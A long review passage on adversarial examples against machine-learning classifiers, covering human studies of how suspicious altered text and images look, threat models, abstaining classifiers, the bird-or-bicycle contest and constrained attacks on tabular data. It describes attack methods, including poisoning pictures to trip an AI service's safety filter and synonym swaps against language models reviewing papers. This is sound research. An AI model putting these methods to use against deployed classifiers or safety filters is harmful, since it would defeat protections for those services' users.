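Morris and colleagues tested whether people could spot sentences altered by TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its label. On sentences from film reviews, judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then made the program use closer synonyms, stay closer to the overall meaning and avoid new grammatical errors. The judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%, but the attack's success rate on film reviews also fell, from 86.6% to 10.6%.

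The stricter program had to start from a given review and replace its words one at a time. A non-suspicious attacker can write a new review, which the experiment did not test, so the results don't show that attackers who have to look ordinary will usually fail. Morris and colleagues conclude only that models are fairly robust to the synonym-swapping attacks of the time.

For images, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, varied how much the inspector knew. They ran ten published evasion attacks and ten published backdoor attacks on six image datasets, and gathered more than 30,000 judgements from computer science students at three institutions. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes a model react to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch.

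| Inspector | What the inspector sees | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Knowledgeable | The image, plus three clean ones from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Referenceless | The image alone | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Only the informed inspectors tested whether an attacked image was indistinguishable from the original. The other two groups judged whether an image looked ordinary, and they missed more attacks. For evasion attacks that spread faint noise over the whole picture, the detection rate was 62.0% when inspectors could see the original and 49.4% when they had only the three clean examples.

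Liu and colleagues were surprised that inspectors with no reference caught more attacks than those with clean examples, and took this as evidence against the common claim that inspectors who don't know the data are easier to fool. The evidence is weak, because the inspectors with no reference also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. The gap between the percentages of attacked and clean images flagged falls from 71 points to 50 to 44 down the table. People with no reference were therefore worse at telling attacked images from clean ones, and caught more attacks because they flagged images more readily.

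The size of a change was a poor predictor of how suspicious it looked. One attack put an Instagram-style filter over the entire picture. Inspectors who had the original noticed this 98.6% of the time, but the two groups without it flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images. All three groups noticed a square patch covering a small part of the picture about 99% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also computed 24 standard measures of image similarity and quality. Eleven of them correlated strongly with how often people noticed an attack when the original was beside it, but none did when the original was missing. The exception was noise spread over the whole image, for which several measures still predicted people's judgements well. A numerical limit on the change can therefore be used in place of human suspicion if the attacker may only add noise, but non-suspicious attackers can also change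 images in many other ways.

### What readers notice in altered text

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the most extensive study of text. It surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks, all of which replace words in an existing text, in this case short reviews of films and businesses. The questionnaire first explained that a program might have replaced some words. Each participant then read five attacked and five untouched reviews in random order, and never saw two versions of the same review.

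Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones. They suspected the least suspicious attack 46.5% of the time and the most suspicious 68.5%, so no attack came close to the rate for untouched text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that attacks should aim for 21.43%, which is a sensible value for $\tau$ because people suspected genuine writing that often.

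Participants also judged whether each review was positive or negative. They agreed with the original label for 88.78% of untouched reviews but only 71.86% of attacked ones. In some cases, then, the attack had probably also failed by changing what the review said, and the classifier was right to change its answer. Agreement was 55.4% for two of the attacks, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants identified 45.28% of the replaced words in the attacked reviews they suspected, and 52.38% in a separate task that told them how many words to look for.

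Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing text attacks are impractical where people are involved. That seems fair for the nine attacks they tested, though the study may somewhat overstate how suspicious these attacks look. It deliberately included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered reviews, with up to 40% of the words replaced. Suspicion rose with the number of replacements, so a real attacker would pick the lightly altered reviews.

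The result is weaker evidence about attackers who write well. Participants also rated how clear each text was. They suspected 86.8% of the attacked reviews in the lowest category for clarity but only 25.5% of those in the highest, which is close to the rate for untouched reviews. The nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021, before attackers could ask a chatbot for many fluent versions of a review instead of relying on clumsy synonyms.

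Later studies have mostly found people less perceptive. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) object in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that a yes-or-no question hides differences of degree. A missing letter could be a typing error, but TextFooler turned "paper thin supporting characters" into "paper lean favours qualities", which few people would write. They asked crowd workers to score each film-review sentence from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They used four attacks, one of which introduces misspellings.

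The average score was 2.05 for original sentences and 2.42 for altered ones. Workers gave a 4 or a 5 to 17% of the originals and 27% of the altered sentences, a much smaller gap than the one Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two studies agree better if any score above 1 counts as suspicion, since about 70% of altered sentences scored above 1. But so did 61% of the originals, so the gap is still only about ten points.

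Careless answers may explain part of the difference. The workers earned 13 US cents per sentence on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Liu and colleagues had given up on the same site because its workers called identical pairs of images different about as often as completely different pairs. Tonni and colleagues used workers with strong records. They also had three colleagues score a small sample, and those three disagreed about as much as the workers did. The task also seems hard. Of 315 sentences that three workers scored, all three gave the same score to only 43.

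In another survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that most of the sentences were altered, which was true in both surveys. The average score over all sentences rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the ranking of the attacks hardly changed and the originals still looked the most human.

Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion scores with eleven standard measures of how closely an altered sentence resembles its original, and no correlation was larger than 0.14 in either direction. This matches the result for photo filters. Keeping an attack close to the original may therefore do little to make it less suspicious to readers.

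Tonni and colleagues then built a program to predict how suspicious people would find a sentence. It averages the predictions of a language model that reads the sentence and a second model that uses 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, counts of grammatical errors and a rating from GPT-4. Its predictions correlated with human scores at 0.515, where 1 would be perfect. They added it to TextFooler as a constraint that kept the predicted score below 2.5. Judges compared 23 of the resulting sentences with TextFooler's usual output, and in 18 cases most of them thought the constrained version looked more human. The sample is small and the researchers selected the pairs, but the result suggests that an attacker can optimise text to avoid readers' suspicion as well as to fool the classifier.

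*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), by the same researchers, examines three giveaways: altered names, inconsistent word endings and words that aren't English. Attacks that avoided these produced fewer especially odd sentences.

Attacks seem to be harder for people to notice in longer texts. The reviews in the Dyrmishi study had at most 50 words, while *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studies attacks on language models that review scientific papers. People with experience of academic writing had trouble finding the synonym swaps even after the researchers told them the paper had been attacked.

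Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people tried to identify which of five texts contained a backdoor trigger. They did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic, and better when it was an inserted sentence that didn't fit its surroundings. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) makes a detector of adversarial text raise false alarms, the reverse of the usual goal. Three annotators agreed with the detector on 87% of unattacked texts but only 41% of attacked ones, so the detector often flagged text that looked fine to people.

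### When nearly every message is genuine

In the Dyrmishi study, half of the reviews each participant judged had been attacked. With that mix, about 74% of the reviews that aroused suspicion had been attacked, so suspicion was a useful signal, but attacks are usually much rarer outside the laboratory.

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is an attack and that readers behave as they did in the study. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and readers suspect about 60 of them. They also suspect 21.43% of the 99,900 genuine messages, or about 21,400. The share of suspected messages that are attacks is

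$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.6033}{0.001 \times 0.6033 + 0.999 \times 0.2143} \approx 0.0028$$

or about 3 in 1,000. The other 40 attacks arouse no suspicion at all.

People would not keep suspecting a fifth of their mail for long. They would presumably relax and then miss more attacks. Even if they still caught 60% of attacks while suspecting only 1% of genuine messages, about 94% of their suspicions would be wrong. Relying on people to notice attacks is therefore a weak defence on its own.

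The need to look ordinary is stronger when people can easily follow up a suspicion and the attacker has a lot to lose from it. A guard can ask a visitor to take off a pair of glasses, which takes a few seconds and barely inconveniences an honest visitor. A banned visitor may be recognised on the spot, while a spammer whose message looks odd loses one message and sends another. The threshold $\tau$ should therefore depend on what happens to an attacker who arouses suspicion, rather than being the same for all attackers.

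### Whether anyone needs an undetectable change

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. They agree that subtlety can help, since it may make an attack easier to deny or let the attacker use the same trick for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input. Vandals who alter a road sign, for instance, don't need drivers to think it is untouched.

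*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that may fit this category. The attacker, perhaps a competitor of an AI service, plants doctored but harmless pictures online to get the service's users blocked. The researchers argue that the changes must be imperceptible so that users don't notice the tampering and the pictures keep circulating.

The method starts with an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels until the filter's internal representation of it resembles those of truly unsafe images. Each pixel can change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or 16 in some tests. The attacker can't know what users will ask the service to do with a picture, so the researchers tested requests they had not used to design the attack, such as removing the background. The attack got between 70% and 86% of these requests blocked, depending on the filter and the pixel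 limit. The attacker needs full knowledge of the filter, and pictures designed for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time. The researchers count this as an advantage, since a competitor wouldn't want the pictures to trip its own filter.

The threat is realistic enough, but users never see the clean versions, so the pictures only have to look normal and be appealing enough to use. An attacker could add film grain, apply a photo filter or take a new photograph under odd lighting. A classifier that resisted every change of up to 16 steps per pixel would still be vulnerable to these attacks.

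The pictures may not meet the researchers' own requirement. As evidence that they do, the researchers offer sample images and scores on LPIPS, a computed measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, but they report no test with human judges. The scores were 0.21 for the smaller budget and 0.31 for the larger. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the highest average score for any attack was 0.122, for a plainly visible watermark, though the images there were mostly much smaller, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues also concluded that a budget of 8 steps is generally too large to go unnoticed, although noise is harder to see in detailed photographs. This may not matter much to the attacker, since a little graininess in a photograph from the internet is unlikely to make anyone suspect sabotage.

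Attackers could face a stricter requirement if somebody holds the original. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset's owner who checks it for tampering. But an owner with both files can compare them by computer, which will find even a single changed pixel. A change that people can't see is still useful against an owner who checks by eye.

Perhaps the best candidate is someone who cares about the picture itself, such as a photographer who wants to publish a portrait that face-recognition software can't match. The photographer has the original and wants the published version to look just as good. But this is only a preference for smaller changes, and a photographer who was worried enough about face recognition would probably accept a slightly worse portrait.

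## Attackers with no restriction

Gilmer and colleagues use the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone to illustrate an unconstrained attacker. The thief has no content to preserve, and nobody is watching who might become suspicious. The phone recognises its owner from a depth image and an ordinary picture of the face, and the thief can hold anything up to the camera, such as a mask, a photograph or a sculpted head. The attack succeeds if the phone accepts anything other than the owner's real face. People had already fooled the iPhone X in this way by 2018.

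The thief does have to make a physical object, which rules out many inputs that a computer could generate. Gilmer and colleagues treat this limit separately because it comes from the attacker's tools. It still helps the defender. For example, a phone that measures depth should reject a flat photograph, no matter how closely it resembles the owner.

### Defending against everything at once

An unconstrained attacker can submit any input that the attackers in the earlier sections can, so a classifier that no input could fool would be safe from all of them. The defender would not have to work out what payload an attacker needs or who might be watching. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to check experiments. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so if a defence appears to do better against the stronger attacker, the researchers probably haven't tested it properly.

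Nobody knows how to build such a classifier for a nontrivial task. On one artificial dataset, Gilmer and other researchers found that an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model mislabelled fewer than 1 in 100 million random inputs. Commercial software is much easier to fool. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, but they posted many pictures it got wrong on Twitter, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

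One remedy is to let the classifier abstain when its confidence is low. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a classifier that always abstains makes no errors but turns away every honest user. If a classifier answers some inputs and its rule for abstaining is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds one input that it answers wrongly can submit that input repeatedly.

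Their solution is to examine a whole batch of new inputs before deciding which to answer. The algorithm trains a classifier, then searches for other classifiers that agree with it on the training data but often disagree with it on the new batch, and abstains wherever they disagree. An attacker who fills the batch with copies of one misclassified input creates this kind of disagreement. The method makes few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstains on ordinary ones, even against a white-box attacker. It could work for a site that rechecks its uploads every night, but a phone that recognizes faces has to decide about them one at a time.

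Abstaining on attacked inputs is hard even when the attacker is norm-bounded. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a reliable detector for changes of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that resists changes of size $\epsilon/2$. Given an attacked input, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is in range. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

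### What abstaining costs honest users

Suppose a classifier receives inputs one at a time, some of them honest and the rest chosen by an attacker. Every wrong label counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an honest input. Abstaining on an attacker's input doesn't count, and the classifier learns the correct label after each round. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that even under these generous rules, any classifier must make on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ errors over $T$ inputs on some very simple problems, if it doesn't know in advance how honest inputs are distributed.

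For example, when $T = 10{,}000$, their attacker divides the inputs into 100 batches of 100. The inputs in each batch are drawn at random from 100 new items, only one of which is positive. One batch is honest and the other 99 are the attacker's, but the classifier cannot tell from the inputs which is which. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has abstained on an honest input. If it answers "negative", the chance that it is wrong is also about 1 in 100, at least until the positive item in that batch has appeared. Errors therefore build up at a similar rate whether it abstains or answers.

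Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, work out the exchange rate between the two kinds of error for an attacker who plans everything in advance. A defender can choose any $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 and get

$$\text{wrong labels} \approx T^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{honest inputs turned away} \approx d\,T^{1-\alpha}$$

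where $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million inputs and $d = 1$, the formulas give 1,000 errors of each kind at $\alpha = 1/2$. Cutting the wrong labels to about 30 raises the number of honest inputs turned away to about 30,000.

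If the defender knows exactly how honest inputs are distributed, Blanchard and colleagues can guarantee much better results. For the same million inputs, the defender gives at most 48 wrong labels and, on average, turns away at most two honest inputs. No real defender has this exact knowledge, but the improvement shows how much it can help to know what ordinary inputs look like.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

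*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest to find a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy.

A defender would submit a model that labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. To qualify, the model would have to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, and could abstain on the rest. It could also abstain without penalty on any picture an attacker sent. Attackers would have white-box access to the model, including its source code, and could submit up to ten pictures a day.

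At least three people would judge each picture, and all of them had to be certain that it showed a bird and not a bicycle, or a bicycle and not a bird. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a toy or a painting. If the model mislabelled even one such picture, the defence was broken. Half of the total prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers or its own team offered a prize for breaking it.

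The 80% rule stops a defender from winning by always abstaining, but it is lenient by the standards of real products. An email service that held back a fifth of legitimate mail would soon lose its customers, though people might tolerate a phone that asked for a passcode one time in five.

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One tried many combinations of shifts and rotations. The other two, SPSA and the Boundary attack, made small changes to pixels. SPSA uses the model's reported probabilities to estimate which changes will help, while the Boundary attack uses only the model's final answers. The table shows the accuracy of four models on the 80% of pictures where each was most confident.

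| Model | Clean pictures | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet photographs | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |

The warm-up shows that researchers could beat these particular attacks when they knew them in advance. Brown and colleagues had expected this modest result. They had written a defence of a few lines of code that completely stopped both pixel attacks without making the model any better. It added random noise to each picture, which kept moving the boundary that the Boundary attack follows. It also rounded the model's probabilities to 0 or 1, so SPSA had no small changes to measure. An attacker who could see the code could easily have got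 around this defence, so the main contest was to let attackers respond to each defence.

The main contest, in which people could have submitted any image of a bird or bicycle, apparently never began, so it has no results. On the project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers still say that they are verifying the entry by Qin and Uesato and "preparing to launch" the full version. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, that notice dates from April 2020 and the code was last changed in September 2020.

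### The payload in an unrestricted attack

The contest's attacker is less free than the phone thief. In the announcement, Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, invite "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including new photographs, composites and computer-generated pictures. But the judges discard random noise, aerial views of parks and birds riding bicycles. For an attacker who wants a bird to pass as a bicycle, the problem is to find

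$$\text{any } x \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{every judge sees a bird in } x \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = \text{bicycle}$$

This is the content-constrained problem, where the required content is a bird. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate that category with almost the same example, in which the attacker may submit any picture that shows a cat.

As with the prohibited picture on the photo-sharing site, the attacker's goal determines the content. This hardly looks like a constraint here because the organisers chose a task on which people nearly always agree. Spam filters and moderators deal with many more borderline cases. A troll may happily post a picture that only half the moderators would ban, but the contest would exclude it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their goal of no confident mistakes may be achievable only for unambiguous tasks.

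The contest therefore tests a general property of classifiers, but it leaves out much of what makes a content constraint difficult in practice, such as deciding what counts as objectionable or checking that a program still works.

Within those limits, the attacker still has vastly more choice than in the norm-bounded game. Brown and colleagues tried to estimate how much more by asking what fraction of all possible images lie close to some image in a standard test set. They assumed 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values each, 40,152 test images, and an attacker who can give each pixel any of 32 values near its original one. Since $229^2 = 52{,}441$, the fraction is at most

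$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{52{,}441}}{256^{52{,}441}} = \frac{40{,}152}{8^{52{,}441}} \approx \frac{1}{10^{47{,}354}}$$

The paper gives 1 in $10^{4{,}494}$, which is an arithmetic error. The calculation also assumes each pixel has only one value, but pixels in colour images have three, which would make the fraction about 1 in $10^{142{,}072}$.

The corrected figure supports the paper's conclusion that the fraction is vanishingly small, but that is a fraction of all possible images, almost all of which look like static and would be rejected by the judges. The relevant fraction for the contest is the share of recognisable bird and bicycle images that lie close to a test image, which nobody knows how to calculate. It is presumably tiny too, because a new photograph of a bird will hardly ever match an old one to within 16 brightness steps at every pixel.

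### How "unrestricted" came to mean realistic edits

"Unrestricted" already had a second meaning in 2018, when *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* used it for any image that looks realistic to people but that the classifier labels differently than they do. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) had called these "generative adversarial examples" in earlier drafts, and noted that another paper had adopted the new name at the same time.

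The attack creates new pictures instead of altering existing ones. It uses a generator, a model that turns random numbers and a chosen class into a picture, and searches for random numbers that produce, for example, a 3 that the classifier labels as something else. Five crowd workers then label each picture or mark it as not legitimate, and the majority decides. More than 84% of the attacks succeeded, even against models hardened against small changes. The attacker must produce a picture that belongs to the chosen class and looks real, so the category combines a content constraint with something close to non-suspicion.

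In later papers, the attacker again starts from a given image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses "unrestricted" for large but realistic changes to a photograph. One of its attacks recolours the photograph with a model built to colour black-and-white pictures. It mostly keeps predictable colours, such as the grey of a road, and changes those of things like umbrellas, which could plausibly be any colour. The other adds texture from a photograph of the class the attacker wants the classifier to report.

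Bhattad and colleagues tested whether their altered photographs looked real by showing crowd workers an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and asking which was realistic. A score of 0.5 would mean the workers couldn't tell. Recoloured photographs scored 0.476 and retextured ones 0.433, so workers chose the altered version a little less than half the time. The paper describes these figures as averages, but its full results show that they are the scores for the best-looking version of each attack. The averages across all versions tested were about 0.45 and 0.42. Two attacks that made only small pixel changes scored about 0.50.

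Looking realistic also made the recolouring attacks less effective. The least convincing one, with a score of 0.427, still fooled the classifier 52% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with 38% for the most convincing one.

In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, these attackers make content-preserving changes and also try to look non-suspicious. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built on this narrower meaning of "unrestricted". A defence that resists such attacks may therefore never have been tested on a picture made from scratch, which the bird-or-bicycle contest would have allowed from the start.

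## Why general methods fall short

A program that could reliably determine whether a picture showed a bird could have won the bird-or-bicycle contest. The organisers had no such program, so they planned to use human judges.

The norm-bounded game avoids this difficulty because a computer can check the size of a change. Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious function that could similarly check whether a picture has kept its content. When people have to recognise the payload, that function would have to solve the same problem as the classifier. A site that could compute $\text{payload}(x)$ for objectionable pictures would block every picture for which it equals 1, so the troll could not get any objectionable picture through.

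The problem is less circular for malware, because testing whether an altered program still works is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar program is malicious. A perfect test for suspicion wouldn't give the defender a perfect classifier either, because a site could use it to check whether a holiday photo looks ordinary but not whether the classifier has mislabelled it.

People can make these judgements, but only in small numbers. Adversarial training on 50,000 pictures, with ten attack steps per picture and 100 passes through the data, would take 50 million judgements if a person checked every step. General methods therefore need a substitute for the human judge.

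### A norm-bounded defence outside its own rules

Researchers usually substitute a limit on the norm of the perturbation for these attackers' actual constraints. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mostly optimise the norm-bounded score directly and don't seem to work under other rules.

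Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues. It was trained against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 2018 nobody had yet broken it under that rule. The new attack changed only the background. It left alone any pixel brighter than 0.7 and any pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one that bright. It could change the rest by any amount, and the classifier was 0% robust to it.

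A second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still got the digit right. It required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error. That median implies that about one random line in nine worked, if all digits were equally vulnerable.

Training with a larger norm limit would not solve the problem, because a limit large enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits. A classifier that gave the same label to every picture within that limit would mislabel some of them.

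The experiment has clear limits as evidence. Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail, because it was designed for one kind of change and other researchers had already beaten it with small changes measured by other norms. They do not say how many digits they tested. Their rule for finding the background works for bright digits on a dark field, and they suggest that someone attacking other images might have to mark the background by hand.

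Both attacks also start from a given digit, so they test the defence only against a content-preserving attacker. A content-constrained attacker, who may submit any picture of a 3, can use the same attacks or draw a new 3, so the defence can't be any safer against that attacker. The experiment doesn't measure how much less safe it would be.

### Measuring similarity with a neural network

A measure that reflects human vision might be a better substitute. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, which compares the internal activity of a neural network when it processes two images. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's activations for image $x$, suitably rescaled, the distance between two images is

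$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Their method, perceptual adversarial training, follows the recipe of Mądry and colleagues but limits this distance instead of the norm of the pixel changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance matches human perception by showing crowd workers an original and an attacked image for one second each and asking whether the images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that workers called different. The workers seem to have paid attention, since they called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

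Perceptual training gave some protection against attacks the model had not been trained on. The test used five attacks on photographs: two kinds of norm-bounded noise, slight warping, recolouring and changes to the JPEG encoding. A photograph counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all five. The best perceptually trained model scored 32.5%, while the best model trained in any other way scored 12.3%. The perceptually trained model labelled 72.6% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 89.1% for an undefended model.

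However, the model did very badly against the type of attack it was trained to resist. The paper's strongest attack, which searches within a fixed LPIPS distance, reduced the model's accuracy to 2.4%. The attack measured distance with a different network from the one used in training, but a model trained with the attack's own distance measure scored only 1.6%, so the mismatch doesn't explain the failure.

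Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that this approach is circular, because some of the best measures of image similarity are deep neural networks, and one purpose of such a measure is to test the robustness of deep neural networks. An attacker can search for images that the measure misjudges much as they would search for images that a classifier misjudges. The human study offers some reassurance, because it included images from two attacks that search within an LPIPS limit. However, those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to find images on which LPIPS and people disagree.

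The method also needs an original image to measure from, and it covers only changes that people would not notice. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover a visible patch stuck onto a picture. It also does not cover an attacker who takes a new photograph. Liu and colleagues found that most measures of image similarity stop predicting what people notice once the original is missing.

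### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Gilmer and colleagues suggested a more practical short-term test, in which researchers list families of changes that keep a picture's content, train a defence on some of them, and test it on the others. They thought this would be more reliable than searching for the worst possible input, because such searches often miss attacks. Follow-up work had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

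*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark of this kind for photographs. It reserves six attacks for testing, including artificial fog and snow that an algorithm adjusts to cause errors. A model scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as the best models trained on that attack.

An ordinary model averaged 14.0 against unfamiliar attacks. Norm-bounded training, which taught the model to resist pixel changes of up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, raised this average to 42.3. Increasing the limit to 32 steps improved the score against norm-bounded attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average against unfamiliar attacks to 31.8.

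In a 2023 version of the paper, later retitled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, eight of which form the main test. Each attack is a program $A$ that distorts an image $x$ according to some settings $\delta$. The attacker may submit anything in the set

$$S_x = \{A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

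The norm limits the attack's settings instead of the pixels. For example, the "Wood" attack overlays wood-grain rings on the image, and its settings control their pattern. The attacks search for the best settings with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for norm-bounded attacks. PGD repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the step goes outside the limit, moves back inside it.

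The benchmark averages a model's accuracy under the eight attacks. A standard image classifier scored 1.6%. Two versions trained against norm-bounded attacks scored 10.0% and 13.9%, but they lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. DINOv2, a large vision model with no adversarial training, scored highest at 27.7%. General progress in computer vision therefore seems to help against unfamiliar distortions, and newer models may well score higher.

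Average accuracy makes the models look safer than they are, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. One model averaged 19.2% accuracy but got nothing right under the JPEG attack. DINOv2's accuracy was 14.2% under the snow attack, so an attacker with all eight methods could reduce it to 14.2% or lower.

Someone must also choose suitable distortions for a benchmark like this and decide how strong they can be. Kaufmann and colleagues used human judges to check that people could still recognise the pictures. The programs that apply these distortions would be useless for testing a malware detector, and even for images they only distort existing pictures.

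### Writing a domain's rules as formulas

For data in tables, such as loan applications or records of network traffic, researchers can sometimes write down rules for which inputs are possible. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), by Thibault Simonetto and colleagues, provides a common language for these rules. They can be linear, like a limit on a sum, or non-linear, like the requirement that the total bytes in a traffic record equal the number of connections multiplied by the average bytes per connection.

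One of the framework's attacks, MoEvA2, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, produces variations of them, and favours those that fool the classifier, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. The same algorithm can be used in different domains, but somebody has to write new rules for each one.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, replaced the genetic search with a faster one based on gradients. For a record $x$ with label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier whose score $f(x)$ should have the same sign as $y$, their attack looks for

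$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimize}} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x + \delta) \le b, \quad y \cdot f(x + \delta) < 0$$

Each row of $g(x+\delta) \le b$ is one rule of the domain, such as a limit on the ratio of debt to income. The attack assigns a penalty for breaking each rule and another for failing to fool the classifier. It changes the record to reduce the total penalty, increases the penalty for any rule that the new record breaks, and repeats. The functions in $g$ can be any differentiable functions.

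Nishad and colleagues tested this method on five datasets, covering loan applications, two kinds of network traffic and two water plants. With equal numbers of search steps and a small population for MoEvA2, the method succeeded more often than MoEvA2 on all five. On loans, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for MoEvA2. With more steps and a larger population, MoEvA2 did better on loans (69.4% to 56.6%) and slightly better on one traffic dataset, but it was much slower. PGD, which does not enforce the rules, succeeded on between 0% and 32.8% of records.

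These results show that one optimiser can work in quite different domains, but they are weaker evidence that the attacks could happen. For the two water plants, the researchers derived the constraints from sensor readings, without being given any physical rules. They looked for linear combinations of readings that stay close to zero in normal operation. An altered record that satisfies these constraints counts as possible, but an engineer would still have to judge whether a pump or valve could produce it.

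The study also searched for a single change that would fool the classifier on many records. The attack succeeded on 75.4% of unseen records from connected medical devices and 49.6% of those from the water treatment plant. All of these records were normal, so the attack produced false alarms, whereas an intruder would usually want attacks to be classified as normal. Nishad and colleagues did not test a defence.

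### Training on attacks that could not happen

Unrealistic attacks, which break a domain's rules, might still produce useful training data, and they usually take much less computation. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained some models on unrealistic attacks and others on realistic ones in three domains, then tested them all against realistic attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each model labelled correctly.

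| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the unrealistic attack introduced typing errors, such as changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. Training on typing errors helped a little, but training four times as long brought no further benefit. Training on TextFooler also protected the models against PWWS, another synonym-swapping program.

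The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable here. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading tool on the successful attacks, and it caught 87.4% of those with typing errors but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Yet spammers have misspelled words for decades, and people often notice TextFooler's odd phrasing, so typing errors may be the more realistic attack on a spam filter.

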